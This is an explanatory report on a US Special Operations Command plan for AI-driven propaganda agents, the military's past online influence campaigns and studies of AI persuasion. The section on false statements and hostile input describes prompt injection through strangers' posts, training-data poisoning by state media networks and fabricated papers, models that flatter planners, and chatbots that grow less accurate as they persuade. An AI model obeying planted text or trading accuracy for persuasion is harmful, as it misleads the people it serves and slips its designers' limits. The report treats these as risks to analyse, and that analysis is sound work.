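Models predict the views of people in poorer and less connected countries less accurately. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. After allowing for things like income and health, countries' actual scores ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models put nearly all of them within half a point of it. They predicted scores only modestly below average for Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest actual scores. The models were older and mostly small, but the pattern persists in newer work. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that models told to answer as a "typical person" give answers close to those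 of Catholic Europe, and that naming another country doesn't change the answers enough.

Models have done better on narrower questions. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, gave models statistics and polling data for 125 countries and asked how willing people thought others were to pay towards fighting climate change. The models were off by about five points on average, but again did worse in poorer, less connected countries. Gallup, the polling company, has found that its own interview-based agents answer enough like real respondents to continue the work, particularly on topics close to those of the original interviews.

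The main difficulty with SOCOM's "comprehensive models of entire societies" would be checking their accuracy, not reaching the necessary size. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that researchers have already run simulated societies of up to a million agents. Checking a simulation's accuracy takes good surveys of the real society, and planners would be most tempted to use a simulation where they have no such surveys.

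### Ten thousand replies a day

To estimate the work of human oversight with invented but plausible numbers, suppose the system drafts 10,000 replies a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each. That is about 83 hours of work a day, enough to occupy ten full-time reviewers without a break. Covering weekends as well would take about 15 reviewers on 40-hour contracts. If 1% of the drafts contain a false statement, the reviewers have 100 to find each day. If they find 90, ten are still published.

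In thirty seconds, a reviewer can read a short reply and notice an insult or a wrong name, but cannot check a claim about fuel in a harbour. Reviewing the same replies at five minutes each would take 833 hours a day and more than 100 reviewers, all of whom would need to read the local language.

Reviewing each reply also slows the system down. If 10,000 replies were spread evenly over 24 hours, about seven would arrive each minute, and four reviewers on duty could keep up at 30 seconds each. But online arguments come in bursts. If the rumour takes off and the system drafts 2,000 replies in an hour, the four reviewers will get through 480. The remaining 1,520 will take more than three further hours, and by then the argument may be over.

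The command could save time by checking fewer drafts. One person could read a random 5% of them in about four hours, but would see on average only five of the 100 false ones. A second model could pick out the risky drafts instead. Say it flags 1,000, including 80 of the false ones. One reviewer could read those in a long day, but the other 20 false replies would go out unread. The reviewer would also find nothing wrong with 92% of the flagged drafts, which makes it easy to start clicking "approve" without reading.

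An officer could also approve the themes and limits of a campaign and leave individual replies to the software. Officers already approve a MISO series before its release, but they can look at the posters first, whereas here they would be approving text that had not been written yet. SOCOM's promise could cover any of these arrangements, but only a check on every reply lets a person decide what the audience reads. At 200 replies a day, that would take one reviewer less than two hours. But SOCOM wants the system so that it can work at a larger scale, and the Pentagon's web operations centre was already short of qualified staff in 2022.

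### False statements, agreeable answers and hostile input

A language model can write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and it often gives an answer when it should give none. Pew Research Center found that real people chose "not sure" about four times as often as their digital twins. The risk of error is greatest where training text is scarce. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that weak coverage of African languages and politics can lead to factual and cultural errors that make fake personas easier to spot. Such errors could expose the operation as well as mislead its audience.

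SOCOM's request for citable "source material" adds another risk. If the system publishes an article containing an error, its collecting stage may later pick up the article, or posts that quote it, as independent evidence. Errors can also return more slowly through training data. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that developers' web crawlers will collect them for training future models. The command could limit its agents to a list of approved facts, but they would have little to say about anything new.

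Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, is more worried about the planners. He told The Intercept that staff trying to understand "a complex and understudied country" may lean heavily on an AI that is likely to tell them "what they already want to hear". Research on simulated audiences supports part of his warning. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites studies in which models drifted towards a "positive average person" and simulated customers showed half the resistance of real people who had declined to buy. A planner who rehearsed a campaign on such an audience would be too confident. Wang's finding that models apply one assumption to a whole country is also consistent with the warning, since a planner may well share that assumption. None of these studies tested how models respond to an officer who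 already has a favourite theory, so that part of the warning is Brooking's own judgement.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that research has shown how easily outsiders can "compromise and divert" agents, and that SOCOM's campaigns could end up producing unintended material. Agents are vulnerable because language models receive instructions and information as one stream of text, so a model can treat a sentence in a stranger's post as an order. SOCOM's system would constantly process strangers' posts, and SOCOM wants it to pay special attention to critics, who have the most reason to plant such instructions.

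Planted text can also mislead a model without containing instructions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave four models fabricated research papers claiming, for instance, that hearing unicorn voices affects people's life satisfaction. Three changed their predictions accordingly and extended the invented finding to similar cases that the papers had not mentioned. The fourth, a Claude model, barely changed its predictions. Training data can bias a model too. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe 2026 research by Waight and others, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on it made open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. An American influence system built on a model trained on such media could therefore be biased towards China from the start.

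Schroeder, Cha and colleagues raise the possibility that an adversary could push a whole group of agents into new behavior, so that the agents abandon the limits their designers set, though this is still a projection for influence work. Designers can reduce the damage from any of these attacks by restricting what an agent may do after it reads outside text. For example, they could make it ask a person before it publishes, but each request would go into the same queue as the 10,000 replies.

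## What online propaganda has the US military already run?

SOCOM had been paying for online propaganda for about 17 years when it asked for AI agents to produce it. Journalists, academic researchers and social media companies uncovered most of what the public knows about that work. Operations that stayed hidden may have been more skilful than the known ones.

### News sites with the sponsor in small print

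The US military funded the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a set of news websites for foreign readers. SOCOM advertised for contractors to run it in 2008, according to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026). The command wanted "rapid, on-order global dissemination" of influence material online, with articles by local freelancers, whom it called "indigenous content stringers". The defence contractor General Dynamics Information Technology won the contract and built ten sites that looked like independent newsrooms.

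Nextgov/FCW's *DOD shutters two 'influence' websites covering Africa* (2015) lists the sites by region: Magharebia for North Africa, Sabahi for the Horn of Africa, Mawtani for Iraq, Al-Shorfa for the Gulf states, Central Asia Online for a region that included Afghanistan and Pakistan, and SETimes for south-eastern Europe. The two African sites mixed regional news with sport and lifestyle articles. A military spokesperson said they offered "moderate voices" as an alternative to extremist websites. In 2011, Foreign Policy magazine reported that some of the network's articles were meant to "whitewash the image of Central Asian dictatorships".

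The sites disclosed their military sponsor, but discreetly, according to a 2013 USA Today article in The Durango Herald. Roy Revie, who studied the network for a doctorate at the University of Bath, noticed that the English pages carried a code for British English. According to Revie, whom The Intercept quotes, SOCOM wanted to avoid any suggestion that it was addressing Americans.

Africa Command said that one of its two sites, Magharebia, had about 6,500 visitors a day, who read 10,000 articles, and that the other, Sabahi, had 1,400, who read 8,000. These are small audiences for whole regions, although Sabahi's average of nearly six articles per visitor suggests that it had some devoted readers. The command's spokesperson said Sabahi had been "instrumental in sowing discord" within al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, because its members quoted the site's articles in quarrels on Twitter.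 That is decent evidence that some of the intended audience read the site, but weak evidence that the site caused the quarrels.

Members of Congress doubted that the sites were worth the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in a restricted 2013 report that the Pentagon had not coordinated them well with the State Department or with its other propaganda programmes. Some diplomats told the auditors that the sites could distort American policy positions. Representative Jeff Denham tried to cut the programme's $19.7 million in funding that year and lost by 238 votes to 185, but Congress ended the programme in December. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014* (2013) barred the Pentagon from spending that fiscal year's money on the initiative, apart from up to $2 million to close it or move suitable parts to "other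 agencies".

The Pentagon read the ban narrowly. In a memo that Nextgov/FCW quotes, the under secretary of defense for policy argued that Congress had ended SOCOM's programme but had not stopped commanders from running influence operations online. The memo authorised transferring the sites to the regional commands, although lawmakers had suggested that agencies outside the military might be better suited to the work. Officials also extended General Dynamics' contract, with a ceiling of $6.9 million, because they feared that the sites would lose their readers and their place in Google News if publication paused.

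Africa Command closed its two sites in February 2015, more than a year after the ban. Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, kept its sites and later renamed them. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) matched the old sites to the new ones using domain records, shared technical infrastructure and social media activity. Al-Shorfa had become Al-Mashareq, and Mawtani had become Diyaruna. Central Asia Online had split into Caravanserai, Salaam Times and Pakistan Forward. The new sites still named CENTCOM as their sponsor, usually on an "About" page.

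### Fake people with few followers

Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory mainly investigated less open propaganda. Graphika is a social media analysis company that has worked for the Pentagon, and the observatory was a university research group. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for breaking their rules on manipulation. They gave the researchers some of the accounts' data.

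Twitter's data covered 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts between March 2012 and February 2022. Some of those accounts belonged to the acknowledged web initiative, and the rest were covert. Meta's data covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, all of them covert. The covert accounts ran a series of campaigns over almost five years, aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. The researchers considered this the most extensive covert pro-Western influence activity that outside investigators had analysed.

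The campaigns used methods already seen in Russian and Chinese campaigns. In the Central Asian group, ten accounts and pages posed as news outlets. One, Intergazeta, copied articles from the BBC's Russian service with small changes, and published Russian text translated so literally from English that it sounded foreign. Its listed contact was a persona with a doctored photo of a Puerto Rican actor. In the Iranian group, many accounts claimed to be Iranian women, and some gave their profession as teacher or political analyst. They posted poetry, food and cats between attacks on the government. Four other accounts praised Iran's hardliners, and the researchers could not establish why.

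AI played a minor role, generating faces for some of the personas. Some accounts also used simple automation. Accounts in the Central Asian and Afghan groups typically posted at 15- or 30-minute intervals, almost always in the first second of the minute, which people rarely do by hand.

The political content ranged from fact to rumour. Accounts publicised Russian atrocities in Ukraine and Amnesty International's work on Iranian prisoners. One Afghan account spread a claim that Iran was returning the bodies of Afghan refugees with organs missing. The account linked to a video from a CENTCOM-sponsored site in which an Afghan official and a nurse made the same unverified claim.

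Few people responded to the posts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. Two videos from the fake Central Asian outlets reached hundreds of thousands of viewers on Facebook, though one of them was about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military, but two accounts are too few to show that this openness attracts followers.

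Neither company publicly named an organisation behind the accounts. Meta said they originated in the United States, and Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as "presumptive" origins. The researchers found links to the military, such as a supposed Iranian in "Cambridge" who shared articles from two CENTCOM-sponsored sites 51 times. Anyone can share a link, so this was suggestive at most. Better evidence came later, from an internal document at X (formerly Twitter) and from a Pentagon official.

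Twitter had treated some military accounts as approved before it removed them. *Twitter let the Pentagon run accounts with deep fake avatars*, by Seitz, recounts a December 2022 report in The Intercept that the company had "whitelisted" fake Arabic-language accounts run by the US military.

In September 2022, Colin Kahl, then the under secretary of defense for policy, gave the commands until the following month to account for all their online psychological operations. The Washington Post broke the story, and The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare* adds that officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had objected to the tactics. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) says part of the concern was that fake accounts can damage a government's credibility even when their posts are true. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University,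 had helped write the Stanford and Graphika report.

### The campaign against China's vaccines

In June 2024, Reuters reported that some of the accounts had spread anti-vaccine messages during the pandemic. Its article, *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and researchers. The campaign began in the Philippines in the spring of 2020, later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, and ended in mid-2021.

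In the Philippines, US military staff and contractors posed as Filipinos on social media. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions, nearly all created in the summer of 2020. They centred on a Tagalog slogan that means "China is the virus". One post called Chinese protective equipment, masks and vaccines fake, and another suggested the vaccine might be rat poison. When Reuters asked X about the accounts, the company judged them to be a coordinated bot campaign and removed them.

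CENTCOM ran its own version for Muslim audiences. Its posts played on a fear that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law forbade them. One image showed a Chinese flag hiding pigs from Muslims waiting for a vaccine. Sinovac, the Chinese manufacturer, said its vaccine contained no pig material, and many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take even a vaccine containing pork gelatin to save lives. X used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to CENTCOM and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. Such data is much firmer evidence than shared links or similar writing, but the finding comes from an internal document that Reuters saw and X did not publish.

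The motive was rivalry with China. Chinese officials had claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Beijing was offering masks and vaccines to countries the US wanted to keep as partners. General Jonathan Braga, who led special operations in the Pacific, pressed for a response. An officer who took part told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

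At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. In earlier years their opposition might have stopped it, because the military needed embassy approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the diplomats by giving competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. That year Congress had also explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones.

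Facebook identified the accounts as fake almost at once. In the summer of 2020, its executives warned the Pentagon that their staff had done so easily and that the accounts were spreading misinformation about Covid. The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism and promised to stop the Covid messages, but it did not. Facebook then complained to President Biden's new National Security Council, which ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging in the spring of 2021. Reuters still found anti-vaccine posts from that April and other deceptive posts about Covid from that summer.

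The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused. Filipinos had other reasons for doubt, including a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 and a long-standing distrust of China. But Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that distrust of Sinovac's vaccine was "incredibly harmful" because it was the only one available in the country at the time.

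A senior Pentagon official admitted to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in developing countries, but gave no details. A spokeswoman defended the military's use of social media as a way to counter "malign influence attacks" and pointed to China's own disinformation. The Philippine health department wanted an investigation, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024).

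The Pentagon had already reviewed the campaign internally. The senior official said the review began in late 2021 and intensified after the Stanford and Graphika report, which had flagged some of the same accounts. The review found other political messages that were "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The Pentagon then cancelled parts of Esper's order, told commanders to work closely with American diplomats again, and restricted messages aimed at broad populations. SOCOM's later wish for "comprehensive models of entire societies" is in tension with that restriction.

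The reviewers also criticised General Dynamics Information Technology, the main contractor, for failing to hide the origin of the accounts, and military leaders for weak control over contractors. The 2022 review changed the rules for secret campaigns but did not end them, and in February 2024 the company still won a $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence services.

### Bought audiences

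In April 2026, The Intercept reported on two newer sites, the Arabic-language Al-Fassel and the Farsi-language Pishtaz News. Both started in 2023 and also publish in English. They supported American policy on Gaza and, from early 2026, the war on Iran. Their "About" pages describe them as products of an international media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". Those pages do not mention CENTCOM, and the sites' Instagram accounts carried no disclosure.

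The Intercept based its case for a military link on many small clues. The older CENTCOM sites had adopted the same disclosure, word for word, after the 2022 exposure. On X, Pishtaz News followed only three accounts, two of which were CENTCOM's official accounts in Farsi and Arabic. Al-Fassel's posts often carried a location tag for Lutz, Florida, near CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa. Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, thought CENTCOM was most likely responsible. Neither CENTCOM nor the Pentagon answered The Intercept's questions, and the sites did not reply.

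In May, DiResta found that the web addresses and page code of Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News contained numbered tags beginning with "gc", and that the same system of tags appeared on five other sites.

| Site | Languages | Audience or main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic, English | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas, Gaza and Gulf security |
| Pishtaz News | Farsi, English | Iran's military, economy and internal repression |
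| Entorno Diario | Spanish, English, Portuguese | Latin America, mainly China's role there |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian | Russian speakers, including Ukrainians near the front |
| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defence |
| BlueShift News | English | Space |
| Focus News | Several | The Indo-Pacific: security, economics and China |

Numbers 2 and 5 in the sequence have no known site. Entorno Diario was the first known Pentagon-linked site of this kind for Latin America, and its operators took it offline after a little over two years.

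DiResta found two more links between the seven sites and the older military ones. Four of the seven shared a Google Tag Manager container, a block of code for managing visitor tracking, with Al-Mashareq, which had named CENTCOM as its sponsor. Google's public advertising records show General Dynamics Information Technology as the advertiser for all seven and for CENTCOM Citadel, an openly military site.

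This is strong evidence of a common operator and a connection to the earlier programme, but it does not show who gives the orders. DiResta could not identify the contract or the chain of approval, and an advertiser does not necessarily control what a site publishes. CENTCOM is unlikely to sponsor all seven, since Latin America, Ukraine and Korea are outside its region. Several commands may share a contractor, or an office above them may pay for the whole network.

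The sites found readers in a new way. DiResta saw no sign that fake personas or a bot network were promoting them. The sites' main X accounts had few followers but collected more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario's Spanish-language account got over 56 million of them from 227 tweets, or nearly 250,000 per tweet. Its English account posted similar material but got only 2,426 views from 135 tweets, about 18 each. Views of individual posts would rise into the hundreds of thousands or millions and then fall back almost to nothing. Paid promotion is the obvious explanation, but it remains an inference because X has no comprehensive public archive of advertisements.

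Meta's archive supports this, showing advertisements for five of the seven sites. Al-Fassel ran separate campaigns for Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt, and Kontur Novosti paid to reach Ukrainian regions such as Kharkiv and Odesa. The Intercept reported that Al-Fassel had about 2,400 followers on X and 7,700 on Instagram, but almost 1.7 million views on one of its YouTube videos about Gaza. Purchased views may explain the difference.

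A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. The posts got few likes, replies and shares compared with views, though DiResta judged that this engagement came from real people. Some of those people were suspicious, including one who asked in Spanish who was paying to advertise a tweet. About 24 users made 31 requests to Grok, the AI assistant on X, to check Entorno Diario's claims. Grok assessed the individual claims, but in the replies DiResta read, it never identified the sites as American government outlets. One reader asked it three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". DiResta found only one user in the network who correctly named the United States as the funder.

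Entorno Diario published mostly accurate articles, but slanted them through its selection and arrangement of facts. DiResta recovered 553 of its pages from July 2023 to September 2025. About 70% of the articles mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none seemed to present Chinese involvement in Latin America favourably. With help from two language models, DiResta checked 42 articles that the site had promoted on X and found one major factual error, which confused Colombia's Gulf Clan and Mexico's Gulf Cartel. Another article implied a link between a woman's murder in Bogotá and a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to one further away. The murder and the delay were both real, but the article's reporting did not support the link.

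That record of accuracy covers only the articles that one site's operators chose to promote. The Intercept found less accurate reporting at Al-Fassel, which described the Houthis in Yemen as "crippled" and able to offer Iran only "verbal support" a day before the Houthis fired cruise missiles at Israel. Al-Fassel also quoted an energy analyst, Umud Shokri, who said the site had never made contact and had probably taken the quotation from earlier public remarks.

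It is not clear who wrote the articles. About a third of Entorno Diario's recovered material came from the news agency Agence France-Presse. DiResta counted 55 bylines across the seven sites and could not verify 31 of them. Some may be pseudonyms for local writers with good reason to hide their names. Others look like jokes, such as the Chinese name for Garfield the cat. Two specialists told The Intercept that a video newsreader Al-Fassel used in January 2026 was probably AI-generated, and one pointed out that he hardly blinked.

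Other Western readers took the material for ordinary journalism. A scholarly article in *Survival* and an annual report from Sweden's defence research agency cited Al-Fassel, and a user posted one of its stories on an American conservative message board. This spillover differs from an effort aimed at Americans. At the end of August 2026, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had quietly given civilian posts to conservative veterans with large online followings, who promoted Hegseth's views and attacked critics. One of them, Kurt Schlichter, had almost 620,000 followers on X, according to La Tercera's *El Pentágono instala secretamente a personas influyentes del ámbito militar*. The veterans were real people who had not disclosed their government jobs, and the report does not connect them to the foreign websites.

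DiResta suggests that the sites may show the Pentagon's approach after the 2022 review, with fewer fake people and more real advertising. The timing fits, since the first of them appeared in 2023. But the military may have kept using covert accounts as well. Those are harder to find than websites with public advertising records, and General Dynamics' 2024 contract was for clandestine work.

### La Tilde

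The clearest sign so far of AI-written military propaganda is La Tilde, a Spanish and English site for Latin American readers. The site was still under development when Biddle (2026) reported on it in *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, published by The Intercept on 2 June. It mixed personal finance advice, such as an explanation of instant payments, with praise for American operations. One article called the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, "The Perfect Operation" and cited information that La Tilde had "obtained exclusively".

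The US government clearly funds La Tilde, because the site's "About" page says so in the same words as Al-Fassel's. The evidence of a military connection comes mainly from one unnamed defense official, who told Biddle that La Tilde was a messaging platform for Special Operations Command South, the headquarters for special operations in Latin America. When Biddle asked about the command's role, its spokesperson, Trevor Wild, sent back the text of the "About" page and declined to say more. His reply confirmed the government's involvement but not the command's.

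Steven McLoud, a spokesperson for Southern Command, the regional command for Latin America, said it "does not fund, operate, or have any official association with La Tilde". His denial does not contradict the anonymous official, who had named the special operations headquarters, not Southern Command. But it makes the chain of responsibility harder to understand, because SOCOM acknowledges on its website that it does online influence work with Southern Command.

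The evidence that the site used AI is good but incomplete. Biddle ran articles through Pangram, a service that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and it flagged several. Such detectors make mistakes, but several flagged articles from one site are stronger evidence than one. The site also had no bylines or named staff, though it claimed to employ "dozens of freelance reporters and content creators". A promotional video showed a newspaper with a garbled headline, a typical fault of AI-generated images. This evidence doesn't show what share of the articles a model wrote, how much people edited them, or which company's model the operators used.

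La Tilde had hardly any measurable audience. When the Italian site InsideOver checked it in June with a tool that estimates web traffic, it had too few visits for even a rough figure (*La Tilde, l'ultimo strumento per la propaganda del Pentagono*). Low traffic is unsurprising for an unfinished site, and paid advertising could quickly increase it, as it did for Entorno Diario.

La Tilde is much less advanced than the system SOCOM described in 2025. On the evidence so far, its operators used AI to produce articles and a video, which a small marketing firm could do with an ordinary chatbot subscription. This matches the lowest of the four levels Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe. The software on the wish list would leave different traces, such as accounts that reply to strangers within minutes and adjust their arguments to each one. Neither Biddle nor DiResta reported such traces,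 and no public evidence ties La Tilde to the wish list.

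## Does AI-generated propaganda change minds?

La Tilde had few readers, but that isn't evidence of how convincing its articles were. Propaganda has to reach people before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps "receive" and "accept". To be useful to a commander, the change in people's views must also last, and preferably affect what they do. Most experiments test only acceptance. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, where researchers make sure everyone sees the message, which a propagandist can't do.

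### Reading an AI-written article

The Intercept called it an open question whether AI propaganda works, and cited one experiment that suggests it can, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The experiment tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, so it is now mainly a historical baseline. It used six articles of about 150 to 300 words that journalists or researchers had linked to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, using a prompt that gave the original's main point in a sentence or two and included three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.

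In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took a survey about the articles' main claims. Each person judged four claims without reading anything about them and two after reading an article. Respondents agreed with 24.4% of claims when they had read nothing about them, 43.5% after a GPT-3 article, and 47.4% after the original propaganda. Two of the eighteen GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim, and once the researchers dropped those, the difference between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. Agreement rose to 52.7% when the researchers gave GPT-3 better instructions and kept only the best of its three articles on each topic. But they chose the best articles based on readers' responses and had only one original per topic, so that last comparison is biased in GPT-3's favor.

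Nineteen points is a big jump for one short article, and the choice of claims probably helps explain it. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few Americans are likely to have had a firm opinion about that, and the article may have been the only thing many readers had ever read on it. A fisherman would probably be harder to persuade about a harbour he has watched all his life. The researchers also measured agreement straight after the reading, then told everyone that the articles came from propaganda sources. That was the decent thing to do, but it prevented them from finding out how long the effect would have lasted.

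*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people in five countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. The participants were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them.

### Arguing with a chatbot

SOCOM wants a system that answers people, so experiments with conversations are more relevant than experiments with articles. Two large studies appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025. For the *Nature* study, researchers assigned people to talk to chatbots instructed to promote one side in a national election. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Opposition supporters in Canada and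 Poland moved by up to 10 points. About one in ten people in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

The chatbots persuaded people mostly by being polite and offering evidence, and they did much worse when the researchers told them not to use facts. Most of the claims that the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the *Science* study, which covered 19 models and almost 77,000 people, found that chatbots in general become less accurate the harder they try to persuade. A plausible reason is that a model prompted to produce more evidence runs out of solid facts. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that a chatbot can also mislead by leaving things out,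 even if everything it states is true. Entorno Diario's articles on China misled in much the same way.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test. Paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI, and compared each result with the effect of a non-political chat.

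| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by about four points.

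The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This limit matters a great deal for covert work because a fake person has to behave like a real one. Readers would soon suspect a supposed dock worker who answered every comment within a second with 300 well-organised words on marine fuel. To stay believable, a persona would have to accept roughly the limits that removed the AI's lead. It would then be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, but the operator could run thousands of such personas. An openly automated account could still reply at full speed.

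Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). If the same is true abroad, SOCOM could not rely on its audience to expose the system's mistakes. Software that learned from people's reactions would not learn to favor the true version of a message, and the reviewers, who already have thousands of drafts to read, would have to do all the checking.

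### Targeting and disclosure

SOCOM asked for messages aimed at particular critics, on the assumption that tailored messages work better. Many people share that assumption, including Jessica Brandt, then at the Brookings Institution, who told a Senate forum in 2023 that language models could make information campaigns more personal "and therefore" more persuasive, as The Intercept recounts. The evidence so far is against it. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and found that all of them changed attitudes, but that neither tailoring the message nor letting people interact with the AI was much more effective than a single generic message. By contrast, other studies have found strong effects from conversation, which may help mainly when the AI uses it to deliver more facts. Profiling critics is intrusive, and there is little sign that it would make SOCOM's messages much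 more persuasive.

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument also doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy, and their support moved by nearly 10 points on average. The effect did not differ meaningfully whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, or there was no label, although over 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

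*Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether an AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories they believed. When people were warned that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than the drop without a warning. An AI that was not told to persuade, but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points. Only the version that could not use evidence or reasoned argument was clearly less effective.

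These results weaken one practical argument for secrecy, since disclosing that AI wrote a message seems to make it hardly any less persuasive. But none of these experiments tested a label saying that the US military wrote or paid for the message, which may matter much more to a reader in Tehran or Caracas than whether software drafted it.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. The experiments mostly tested persuasion in this sense, though false claims make the two harder to separate. A persona deceives people about who is speaking even when everything it says is true.

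### How long the effect lasts

The *Nature* and *Science* studies found that after a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, said that effects lasting that long are comparatively rare in social science.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in their policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still more persuasive, by 1.5 points.

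The researchers also tested behaviour in a separate experiment, where people who had just talked to an AI or a professional canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations.

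A short effect is enough for some military purposes, such as calming a port until a ship leaves. Lasting attitudes in favour of the United States, which Richards gave as the strategic aim of this work, are much harder to produce. They would probably take repeated contact, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

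One field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested repeated, covert persuasion. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

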